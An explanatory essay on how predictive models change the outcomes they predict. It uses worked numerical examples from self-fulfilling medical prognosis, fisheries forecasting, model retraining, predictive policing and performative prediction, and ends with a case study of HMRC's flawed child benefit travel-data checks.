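Under the new policy, 100 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months, and nobody lives longer. Yet the model appears to have improved. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones. Before the change, 350 of 550 survivors had slow tumours and 300 of 450 deaths were among patients with fast tumours, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Afterwards, the figures are 350 of 450 and 400 of 550, which gives 0.75. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre stopped treating the patients who were predicted to die, and more of them died.

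van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this story into a theorem. They call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it. They call it harmful for a group of patients if that group does worse than under the old policy. Their result applies to a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. It also has three assumptions:

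- The old policy treated everybody or nobody.
- The new policy treats one of the two groups and not the other.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. When a hospital moves from treating everybody to treating only one group, only the other group's treatment changes. The AUC then rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows. In the radiotherapy example, the group whose treatment changed already had the worse outlook, so the gap could widen, and the AUC rise, only if those patients did even worse.

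Anyone who knows the old policy, the new rule, and whether the AUC rose or fell can therefore work out if the model did harm.

| New rule | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a bad outlook | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
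| Treat patients with a bad outlook | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC is a bad sign in half of these situations and a good sign in the other half. The model's accuracy on old data isn't in the table because it doesn't affect the result. A model that performed very well in every test before the hospital adopted it can still be harmful.

The bottom row matters because a hospital could easily withdraw a helpful model. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, the rest have a 10% risk, and none of them take a heart drug. The clinic starts giving the drug to the high-risk half, and their risk falls to 20%. This prevents a quarter of all heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Somebody who watched only the AUC might conclude that the model had stopped working.

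van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of treatment effects and kept only the settings in which the treatment helped on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, even when the effects weren't extreme and the treatment worked about as well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. We can't tell from these simulations how common the problem is in real hospitals.

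The danger is greatest when doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators during a pandemic and the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Withholding treatment harms these patients if it would have helped them. The score's accuracy doesn't show whether it would have, because a patient who dies untreated fits the prediction even if treatment would have saved her.

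Zezulka and Genin report that, in Swiss administrative data, workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain the most. If an employment office used a risk score to exclude these workers from training as hopeless cases, many would stay unemployed, which would make the score look accurate.

### What calibration can reveal

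Calibration, which compares predicted with actual survival, does expose the mistake in the radiotherapy example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving, but only 20% survived after the change. However, researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues. They add that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to focus on predictive performance, which isn't enough to catch these harms.

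Poor calibration doesn't always mean harm either. In the heart drug example, the model predicted a 30% risk and the clinic observed 20%, which is what the clinic wanted. Whether the error indicates harm depends on its direction and on whether anything else changed at the same time.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it only if using it left the outcomes unchanged. Each group's estimate would have to match both its old outcome rate and its new one, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is

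(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment),

which is zero only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on that group.

They conclude that a model calibrated at both times is useless for decisions. This seems too strong, because the proof covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer centre had used the same survival estimates but treated only the patients with the worst outlook, survival would have stayed at 40% for fast tumours and 70% for slow ones. The model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and the centre would have met its original aim of reducing overtreatment, since half of the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

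The theorem also applies narrowly, because real models use many features and doctors rarely treated everybody or nobody in the past. The pneumonia example does not meet the assumption of a uniform old policy, since doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care more often than other patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They recommend their table only for judging a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer trials that compare patients' outcomes with and without the model.

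The theorem covers a single change of policy. If a hospital retrained the radiotherapy model on its new patients, the model would predict even lower survival for fast-growing tumours and would again be calibrated.

### The forecast trap

The pneumonia and radiotherapy models did not account for the action. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2021) shows that even when models predict the result of each possible action, choosing between them by forecast accuracy can lead to the worse decision.

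His example is a simulated fishery. Each year a manager observes the size of the stock and decides how much to catch, and the fish left behind then grow and breed. The manager wants the largest total catch over time, with each year's catch counting 1% less than the previous year's. The candidate models use a standard equation, in which a stock of size S grows in a year by

r × S × (1 − S/K).

Here r is the growth rate and K is the size at which the stock stops growing. Model 1 has r = 2 and K = 16, and model 2 has r = 0.5 and K = 10. In the simulation, the stock actually grows by 0.002 × S⁴ × (1 − S/10) each year, plus some random variation. Neither model can match this formula exactly. These equations give the following growth figures.

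| | Growth from a stock of 5 | Growth from a stock of 8 | Growth from a stock of 10 | Stock that grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Reality | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 8 |

Model 2 forecast better than the other model, both with and without fishing. Boettiger scored both models on 100 simulations of 100 steps each, using a rule that penalises forecasts for being inaccurate or vague. The rule is "strictly proper", which means that no forecast can score better on average than the true probabilities.

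But model 2 leads to worse fishing decisions. When random variation is small, the best policy is roughly to leave the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the rest. Model 1 correctly puts that size at 8, while model 2 puts it at 5. A stock of 8 actually grows by about 1.6 a year and a stock of 5 by about 0.6, so a manager who trusts model 2 ends up with fewer fish and well under half the sustainable catch. In Boettiger's simulations, model 1 also produced larger stocks and substantially higher returns.

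Model 1 predicts badly but still leads to good decisions because the manager observes the stock before deciding on the catch. The model predicts that a stock of 8 will double to 16, when it will really reach about 9.6. The manager sees 9.6, leaves 8 and catches 1.6. If he had to fix the catch in advance from the forecast, he would plan to take 8 out of 9.6 and would nearly wipe out the fishery. The example therefore depends on the manager observing the stock accurately, which is far from guaranteed in a real fishery.

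Learning from experience makes matters worse. Boettiger simulated a manager who began 99% confident in model 1 and updated this belief each year. The first update reversed it, and the manager became nearly certain of model 2. The resulting catches were worth only 31% of what the manager could have expected from sticking with model 1. Widening the choice to 42 models barely helped.

Boettiger reports that the stocks and catches kept matching the chosen model's predictions, so the manager had little indication of a problem. The equations suggest that a careful manager might notice a discrepancy, because from a stock of 5, model 2 predicts an average of 6.25 the next year, while the real average is about 5.6. Halving the model's growth rate, r, to 0.25 would make that forecast exactly right, but the model would still show the fastest growth at a stock of 5. The manager would conclude that the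 fishery is unproductive and keep overfishing it, even though overfishing is causing the low growth.

The trap can occur, but doesn't always, when the true process isn't among the candidate models and some other model would lead to the same best policy as the truth. Boettiger argues that the second condition is common because very different models can recommend the same policy. The best policy is often a simple rule, and managers can usually choose between only a few actions.

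None of this is a reason to prefer bad forecasts. Boettiger gave model 1 a growth peak in the right place, which a real manager couldn't have known. Most models that forecast as badly as model 1 would probably give bad advice too. It is better to test the feature that the decision depends on, in this case by letting the stock recover and measuring how fast it grows at different sizes. Boettiger notes that a sufficiently flexible model with data from enough of those sizes would avoid the problem in this example, but he warns that real ecosystems are much more complex.

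### Knowing who will fail and knowing what would help

The fishery manager has one kind of action and only has to decide how much of it to take. A school or hospital usually has several, and people with the same risk may need different ones. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) argues that predicting the outcome is rarely the best way to choose among these actions.

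One example is a college that wants more students to return for a second year. Some students leave because a job takes up their time, and others because they never learned the necessary calculus. Financial aid would help the first group and tutoring the second. Midterm grades may predict very well who will leave, but they don't show which kind of help a student needs.

Suppose that, of 1,000 students, 20% have too little time and 20% lack the calculus, independently of each other. A student stays only if she has neither problem, so 640 stay. Another 160 leave only because of time, 160 only because of calculus and 40 because of both. The college can give each student one kind of help. Keeping a student is worth 1, and helping one costs 0.3. The college can find out only one thing about each student: a perfect forecast of whether she will leave, her result on a calculus test, or whether calculus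 is her only problem.

| What the college finds out | Accuracy in predicting who leaves | Students tutored | Extra students who stay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | 100% | 360 | 160 | 52 |
| Who lacks the calculus | 84% | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| Whose only problem is calculus | 80% | 160 | 160 | 112 |

The ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by usefulness. With a perfect forecast, the college tutors 200 students whom tutoring can't keep enrolled. If tutoring cost 0.5 per student, the forecast would be worthless, because tutoring all 360 students it flags would cost 180 and keep only 160. The calculus test would still bring a net gain of 60.

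Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that when the outcome and its causes are all yes-or-no, a perfect prediction of the outcome is the most useful single thing to measure only if there is a "sufficient" action, one that brings about the good outcome for everybody regardless of their circumstances. They prove a similar result for a prediction combined with other measurements.

A forecast can still be very useful even if it is less useful than the best alternative. If the college had both the calculus test and the perfect forecast, it could tutor everyone who failed the test and give aid to those who passed but would otherwise leave, for a net gain of 212. Replacing the forecast with a survey about students' jobs would raise the gain only slightly, to 224, the most the college could achieve. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows how every cause affects the outcome and can measure any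 combination of causes. A real college already has midterm grades on file but might have to pay for any other data.

### When risk is the right target

It makes sense in several situations to act on the baseline risk, E[Y(0)|X], and ignore differences in the treatment effect. One is when people at higher risk also gain more, as van Amsterdam and colleagues expect with preventive heart drugs. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, someone with a 30% risk gains 6 percentage points and someone with a 10% risk gains 2, so ranking patients by risk or by benefit gives the same order. But the model has to predict the risk without the drug. If many patients in the records were already taking it, the model will underestimate how much patients need it.

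Liu, Raji and colleagues also use an example from Kleinberg and co-authors, in which someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs a forecast of rain, because taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and its benefit if it rains is already known. Prediction can also be enough when an action is "sufficient", meaning so effective that differences between people hardly matter. In Los Angeles, the California Policy Lab has helped predict who will become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash benefits. Liu, Raji and colleagues think prediction is adequate for this if the money is extremely effective at preventing homelessness.

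The effect of an intervention can also be hard to estimate. In a hypothetical trial of 2,000 similar people, half receive a drug. Heart attacks occur in 10% of the untreated half and 9% of the treated half. The standard error of the baseline risk is about 0.9 percentage points, which is small compared with 10%. The standard error of the effect is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the one-point effect itself. An office that ranked many small groups by their estimated effects would mostly be ranking random errors, and the top groups would look better than they are because of the optimizer's curse. The office may well make better decisions by using a good estimate of risk instead.

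The relationship between people's risk and how much they gain from help varies, so it has to be measured. In the Swiss data, training programmes tended to be more effective for workers at higher risk. But Liu, Raji and colleagues discuss an American system that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 and required those with high scores to attend employment services. A 2003 study by Black and co-authors found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, even though the model predicted better than earlier models in other states.

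Some people would give priority to those in the greatest need even if others would gain more. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this, but they want officials to state those reasons openly. Cook County, Illinois, used risk thresholds to recommend that judges release some defendants under electronic monitoring. In an exploratory analysis, monitoring's estimated effect on missed court dates was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, and larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that officials who think riskier people deserve more scrutiny should defend that as a moral position and not assume that it is efficient.

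Zezulka and Genin propose giving decision-makers estimates of what would happen under each available action, so that people with different priorities can argue from the same numbers. They imagine a dispute over training places between "doves", who want to help the workers at highest risk, and "hawks", who think this wastes money on people who won't benefit. Ordinary risk scores can't settle this dispute. The Swiss estimates suggest that giving places to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall, which could satisfy both sides.

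## What happens when a system's actions change the data it learns from?

The cancer centre kept using the same model while its patients' survival changed. Developers often retrain a model on recent records instead, and those records reflect any actions people took in response to its earlier predictions.

### Retraining after treatment

In an invented example, 1,000 patients a year come to a hospital with the same risk factors, and 30% of them would have a stroke without treatment. A drug cuts this to 10%, and doctors prescribe it whenever the predicted risk is 15% or more. The model predicts 30%, so everyone gets the drug and 100 people have strokes. The developers retrain the model on that year's records, and it now predicts 10%. Doctors stop prescribing the drug, and 300 people have strokes the next year. Retraining then raises the prediction to 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

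An average of 200 people a year have strokes, twice as many as if the hospital had kept its first model. Training on all past years makes lapses in treatment rarer but doesn't end them. When the pooled stroke rate drops below 15%, doctors stop treating patients, and the additional strokes push the rate back up. The rate ends up hovering around 15%, so patients go untreated in about one year out of four.

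*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "naive" updating for refitting a model to data changed by the actions it prompted, without accounting for those actions. In one of the paper's examples, a flu risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new assessment suggests that people no longer need the vaccine.

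Doctors often adjust how intensively they treat a patient to the predicted risk instead of following a cut-off. Suppose a patient's risk of stroke without treatment is 30%, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough treatment to cut the actual risk by half a point. A prediction of 30% brings the risk down to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, which leads to less treatment and a risk of 22.5%, and later rounds settle at 20%. If each point of prediction cut the risk by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 30% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that with repeated updating, predictions generally either settle or alternate, depending on how strongly outcomes respond to them.

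Once the predictions settle at 20%, they are accurate, because a 20% prediction leads to treatment that leaves patients with a 20% risk. But patients were better off under the original model, which overestimated their risk after treatment and kept their actual risk at 15%.

Better statistical methods don't solve this. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting method improves with each update but the score's observed performance gets worse, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

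Modelling the drug's effect explicitly would help, but if everyone with a given risk gets the drug, the new records contain no untreated patients for comparison. Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. If the invented hospital left 50 of its 1,000 patients untreated, about 15 of them would have strokes instead of 5. A model retrained on this group would correctly keep recommending the drug in more than 99 years out of 100, and total strokes would average about 110 a year instead of 200. Because the 50 patients would face a higher risk of stroke, Liley and colleagues want hospitals to consider the ethics carefully. Naive updating is harmless if nobody acts on the score, for example if doctors use it only to tell patients their prognosis.

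### Records that grow where police patrol

The hospital recorded every stroke, but police officers discover crimes only in the places they visit, so a system that sends them where they found crime before also determines where they will find it next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes, and if she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

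Suppose that North and South have equal crime and one record each, and that the officer finds a crime on every visit. A coin toss sends her to North on the first day, so the records stand at 2 to 1. She now has a two-thirds chance of going to North again. If she does, the records become 3 to 1 and the chance rises to three quarters. A visit to South after that would lower it to 60%. As the records pile up, each new one changes the chance less, and it settles down. Starting from one record each, North's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, so there is an even chance that one area will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

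A longer history makes the result less random but no fairer. If past patrols left North with 60 records and South with 40, North's final share of records will usually be between 50% and 70%. Further patrols don't tend to correct the imbalance, even though crime is equal in the two areas.

If the areas' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols the system sends to the area with more crime approaches 100% over time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. With a difference that small, the shift is extremely slow. Starting from 100 records in each area, it would typically take trillions of records for the second area's share to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would take about 9,000.

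The process can be much faster if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Patrols that matched the estimates would have spent 56.7% of their time in the area with more estimated drug use. Within 1,000 simulated days, the system sent nearly all patrols there.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports match true crime rates and make up half the weight of the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the busier Oakland area's share at about 60%, which is only slightly too high. But they warn that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area. In their simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the loop persisted even with many reported incidents.

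Their correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police go to an area. Suppose North gets 90% of the patrols and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 1,000 visits, officers find 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. The system drops 90% of North's records and 10% of South's, which leaves 9 from each, so the patrols gradually even out. In simulations of both the urn and PredPol, the correction brought the patrol shares close to the correct values. It assumes that visiting officers find crime at the true rate, so it may fail if they look harder in one area than in the other. The simulations show how such a system could behave and aren't evidence of what any police force did.

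Employers and lenders have a similar problem, since they learn how well someone works or repays only if they hired that person or approved the loan.

### Stable models and good ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of predictions that influence their own targets. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

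PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Finding the optimal model is much harder because nobody has seen most of the data that the candidates would produce.

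Their biased-coin example can be adapted to lending. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. The model predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for risky borrowers and 50% − θ for safe ones. A bad score means a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the actual default rates become 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ. Repeated retraining raises the prediction for risky borrowers from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually towards 75%.

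| Model | Predicted default, risky borrowers | Actual default, risky borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, which pushes the two groups' default rates further from 50%. This makes outcomes easier to predict, which reduces prediction error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so the calculation doesn't count the harm to risky borrowers, who are worse off under this model.

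Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. This condition requires that people not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The stroke example violates it because a tiny change in a prediction near 15% can change the actual risk by 20 percentage points. No prediction is stable in this example, since any prediction of 15% or more leads to a risk of 10%, and any lower one leads to a risk of 30%.

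Even a stable model can lead to bad outcomes. Zezulka and Genin illustrate this with the pneumonia patients who have asthma. If doctors send these patients home when the predicted risk is low and admit them when it is high, neither prediction comes true. To be accurate, the model must predict a middling risk that leaves doctors unsure what to do. With the invented figures from the previous section, a prediction of 19% would be perfectly calibrated if it led doctors to admit half of the asthma patients. Of every 100 such patients, 19 would die, compared with 8 if doctors admitted them all.

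*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence the data but whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from real outcomes. It considers separately whether such predictors are valuable.

Predicting what would happen without the system avoids some of these problems. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, a model with this target can also stay stable under retraining. Such a model doesn't minimise performative risk. In the stroke example, it would keep predicting 30% while only 10% of patients had strokes, so it would look badly calibrated, but doctors would keep prescribing the drug.

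### Learning from one's own actions

People can fall into similar loops without any software. An earlier section described how beliefs converge on the best-fitting wrong model when no candidate is true. If the data depend on what someone does, which model fits best depends on that too. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this situation. A person is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

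- Her actions are the best ones according to her beliefs.
- Her beliefs give weight only to the models that best fit the results of those actions, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium, even though the beliefs there may be false.

In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a test. Her feedback has no effect, and a student's results on two tests are independent, so students who do badly usually do better next time and those who do well usually do worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the instructor doesn't allow for it. If she praises everyone above average and criticises the rest, the criticised students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations and the praised ones decline by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works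 and starts to criticise students who did fairly well.

Dishonest feedback damages the teacher's reputation, which limits how much of it she gives. If the penalty is about 1.8 times a student's distance from the average, she ends up criticising 84% of the class. The few students she still praises did exceptionally well, so their results then fall by about 1.5 standard deviations, which makes praise look even worse than before.

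### Overconfidence and blame

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies someone who is certain he is more able than he is. When results disappoint him, he blames something else and changes his behaviour accordingly. The change makes his results worse, and he takes them as further evidence for his explanation.

Some invented numbers for one of their formulas show how this works. A team leader and his colleague both have an ability of 50, but the leader is sure that his own is 60. The best number of tasks to delegate equals the colleague's ability, and output is

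leader's ability + colleague's ability − 0.5 × (distance from the best number of tasks).

The leader starts by correctly delegating 50 tasks. He expects an output of 110 but gets 100. He attributes the shortfall entirely to his colleague being less able than he thought, and an ability of 43.3 fits the result. He therefore delegates 43.3 tasks and waits to see the new average.

| Tasks delegated | Output he expects | Output he gets | New estimate of colleague's ability |
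|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | 100 | 43.3 |
| 43.3 | 103.3 | 96.7 | 38.9 |
| 38.9 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 35.9 |
| 30 (eventually) | 90 | 90 | 30 |

The process stops at 30 because the leader now gets exactly what he expects. Heidhues and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, his forecast errors would be indistinguishable from ordinary random noise. If he had never been able to change the number of tasks, his estimate would have stayed at 43.3 and output at 100.

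Higher stakes make the error worse. If the loss from each misallocated task is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the leader ends up delegating nothing and output falls to 60, because the larger losses make the colleague look even less able.

The laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory and reports that letting a biased person experiment can be counterproductive. A later paper by Heidhues, Koszegi and Strack (2021) applies related methods to other misinterpretations, such as a firm's wrong model of demand.

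Heidhues and colleagues note that the unrealistic belief could be about a technology or policy instead of the person's own ability. By the same logic, an agency certain that its fraud score worked well might blame disappointing results on claimants becoming more dishonest. If it then tightened the rules in a way that led honest people to make more mistakes, the new errors would seem to confirm its suspicion.

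### When feedback corrects the error

An underconfident leader does much less damage. If he believed his own ability was 40, output would exceed his expectations, so he would overrate his colleague and delegate too much. But the resulting loss would make him less optimistic about his colleague. He would settle at 56.7 tasks and an output of 96.7, compared with 90 for the overconfident leader. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in this kind of example, an underconfident person's loss can never exceed his underconfidence, while an overconfident person's loss can be many times his overconfidence.

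Two errors can also cancel out. If the best decision depended only on the team's total ability, the overconfident leader would underrate his colleague by as much as he overrated himself, and would still choose correctly. Similarly, Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who wrongly believes that every extra pound of income is taxed at the same rate. She fits a straight line to her tax bills, and under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions its slope matches the average tax on an extra pound at her level of income, so she works the right amount. Another worker assumes that an extra pound is taxed at the same rate as her income overall. If she pays 20% overall but would pay 40% on any extra income, she works too much, and she doesn't discover her mistake from her tax bills.

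Feedback can also limit an error when the results of acting on a model contradict it. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units or charge 10 and sell 2. His model of demand can't match both figures. After he has charged the low price for a long time, the model predicts that he would sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. He tries the high price, sells only 2 units and returns to the low price. In equilibrium he charges the low price 35 times out of 36, so his wrong model costs him only about 2% of his revenue.

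Deliberate exploration also helps, but it can't find the true model if that model isn't among the candidates. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) studies Thompson sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly picks a model at random according to its current probability, takes the action it recommends, and updates the probabilities. When none of the models is true, the algorithm quickly rules out the clearly worse ones. But in simulations its best guess never settled on one of the rest, and its average loss per round levelled off instead of shrinking towards zero. Dai describes the loss as fairly robust compared with the loss under a correct model, so the practical damage may be small in some cases. The analysis is preliminary.

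The overconfident leader would also benefit from trying different options. If he delegated every number of tasks from 0 to 100 equally often, the ability that best fitted the results would be about 42, much closer to the truth than 30. His formula would still be wrong because he would be certain that his own ability was 60. But he would see from the results that output peaked at 50 tasks, and he could choose that number without the formula.

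## What happened when public agencies acted on incomplete records?

The overconfident team leader could repeat his mistake forever because his results matched his expectations. A benefits agency that wrongly accuses people of fraud is more likely to discover its mistake, because some of them will complain. The British tax authority took about ten weeks to notice a problem. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials carried on for years, even after lawyers had warned them.

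Two of the three systems were simple and used no machine learning. Britain's compared one set of records with another, and Australia's divided a year's income by the number of fortnights in a year. The Dutch tax administration did use machine learning, but a harsh repayment rule caused much of the damage there.

### A missing flight home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. Most parents don't have to confirm that they are still eligible until a child turns 16, so HMRC could keep paying a family for years after it moved abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which looked them up in its airline passenger records.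 If the records appeared to show that a parent had been abroad for at least 12 weeks, HMRC treated the family as possible emigrants.

This was a data-matching rule with no estimated parameters, and it didn't learn from its results. HMRC told the auditors that its staff made each decision to suspend payments or end a claim.

HMRC tested the rule in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them, for example because the claimant had died. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If someone had a continuing job in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC took no action against the family. It opened enquiries into the others, immediately suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

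The pilot looked successful. HMRC judged 61% of the claims it had suspended to be ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million of incorrect payments, and it expected the full scheme to save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually asks for at least £3.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the early payroll check. The National Audit Office compares the results of the two stages.

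| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Cleared by an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before suspending payments, and 1,411 of the 3,656 claimants who lost their payments (39%) were eligible. In the rollout, HMRC suspended all 23,794 claims and only later checked payroll records. At least 14,156 of those claimants (59%) were eligible.

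Dropping the check explains only part of this increase. If HMRC had cleared the same 5,327 people in advance, it would have suspended 18,467 claims, and 48% of them would still have belonged to eligible families. One possible reason for the rest is that the rollout looked for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and discovered it only after the rollout began. HMRC's explanation is that it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to confirm eligibility, so some of the people counted as eligible may not have been.

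### Why the inference failed

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the travel data couldn't establish where somebody lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. Many people who live in the UK have a record of a flight out and no record of a flight home, just as people who move abroad do.

Some of the families wrongly targeted in HMRC's child benefit crackdown had never left the country. Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, and those details stay in the data even if the passenger cancels or misses the flight. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that one woman lost her child benefit after her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. Another woman had missed a flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

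Others came home by a route that wasn't in the data, because the matching used only flights. Someone who flew to France and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to have stayed there. People in Northern Ireland often use Dublin Airport and drive home across the land border. British and Irish citizens can move freely between the UK and Ireland, and the National Audit Office says the data had documented gaps on these routes.

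There were also plain errors, such as travel records attached to the wrong person. Some claims were for children born after the supposed emigration, and the longer search period made such claims more likely.

The rule did worst in Northern Ireland. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible. The committee had already asked why the pilot hadn't revealed this. HMRC's Jonathan Athow replied that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

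This explanation isn't convincing. If 90% of those 140 people were eligible, about 126 of them would have been cleared, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. The error rate may have been lower in the pilot because it covered a shorter period. But if the rate was similar, 140 cases were enough to reveal the problem, and it was missed because nobody had counted Northern Ireland separately.

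### How HMRC came to drop the check

HMRC had intended to staff the rollout with people experienced in checking tax credit claims, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary workers. Managers judged the payroll check too complicated for them. It involves deciding, for example, whether a payment is a wage or a pension and whether the employer is really in the UK. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process.

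The same workshop approved a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information about families who might keep their entitlement abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The letter ran to 14 pages and had 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. Without testing it first, HMRC sent it to everyone who had flown to those countries, including British citizens returning from a holiday. The longer letter made it harder for eligible people to correct HMRC's mistake, which was about to become more frequent.

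HMRC assessed the scheme's impact before the rollout and recognised that some eligible families would temporarily lose their payments. It described this as a "small additional administrational burden" that would affect less than 1% of recipients, and preferred it to asking all families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly.

The 1% figure was correct but not very informative. HMRC wrongly suspended about 14,000 families, which is only 0.2% of 6.9 million but well over half of the families it suspended. The share of suspensions that were wrong is the figure to compare with the threshold for acting. HMRC carried out no formal risk assessment of removing the check, and its internal auditors found in December 2025 that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

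The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing, based on the pilot, didn't catch the change either. Its remit didn't cover what HMRC did with the matches afterwards, and HMRC didn't tell it about the changes it was planning. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it now asks agencies to declare them every year.

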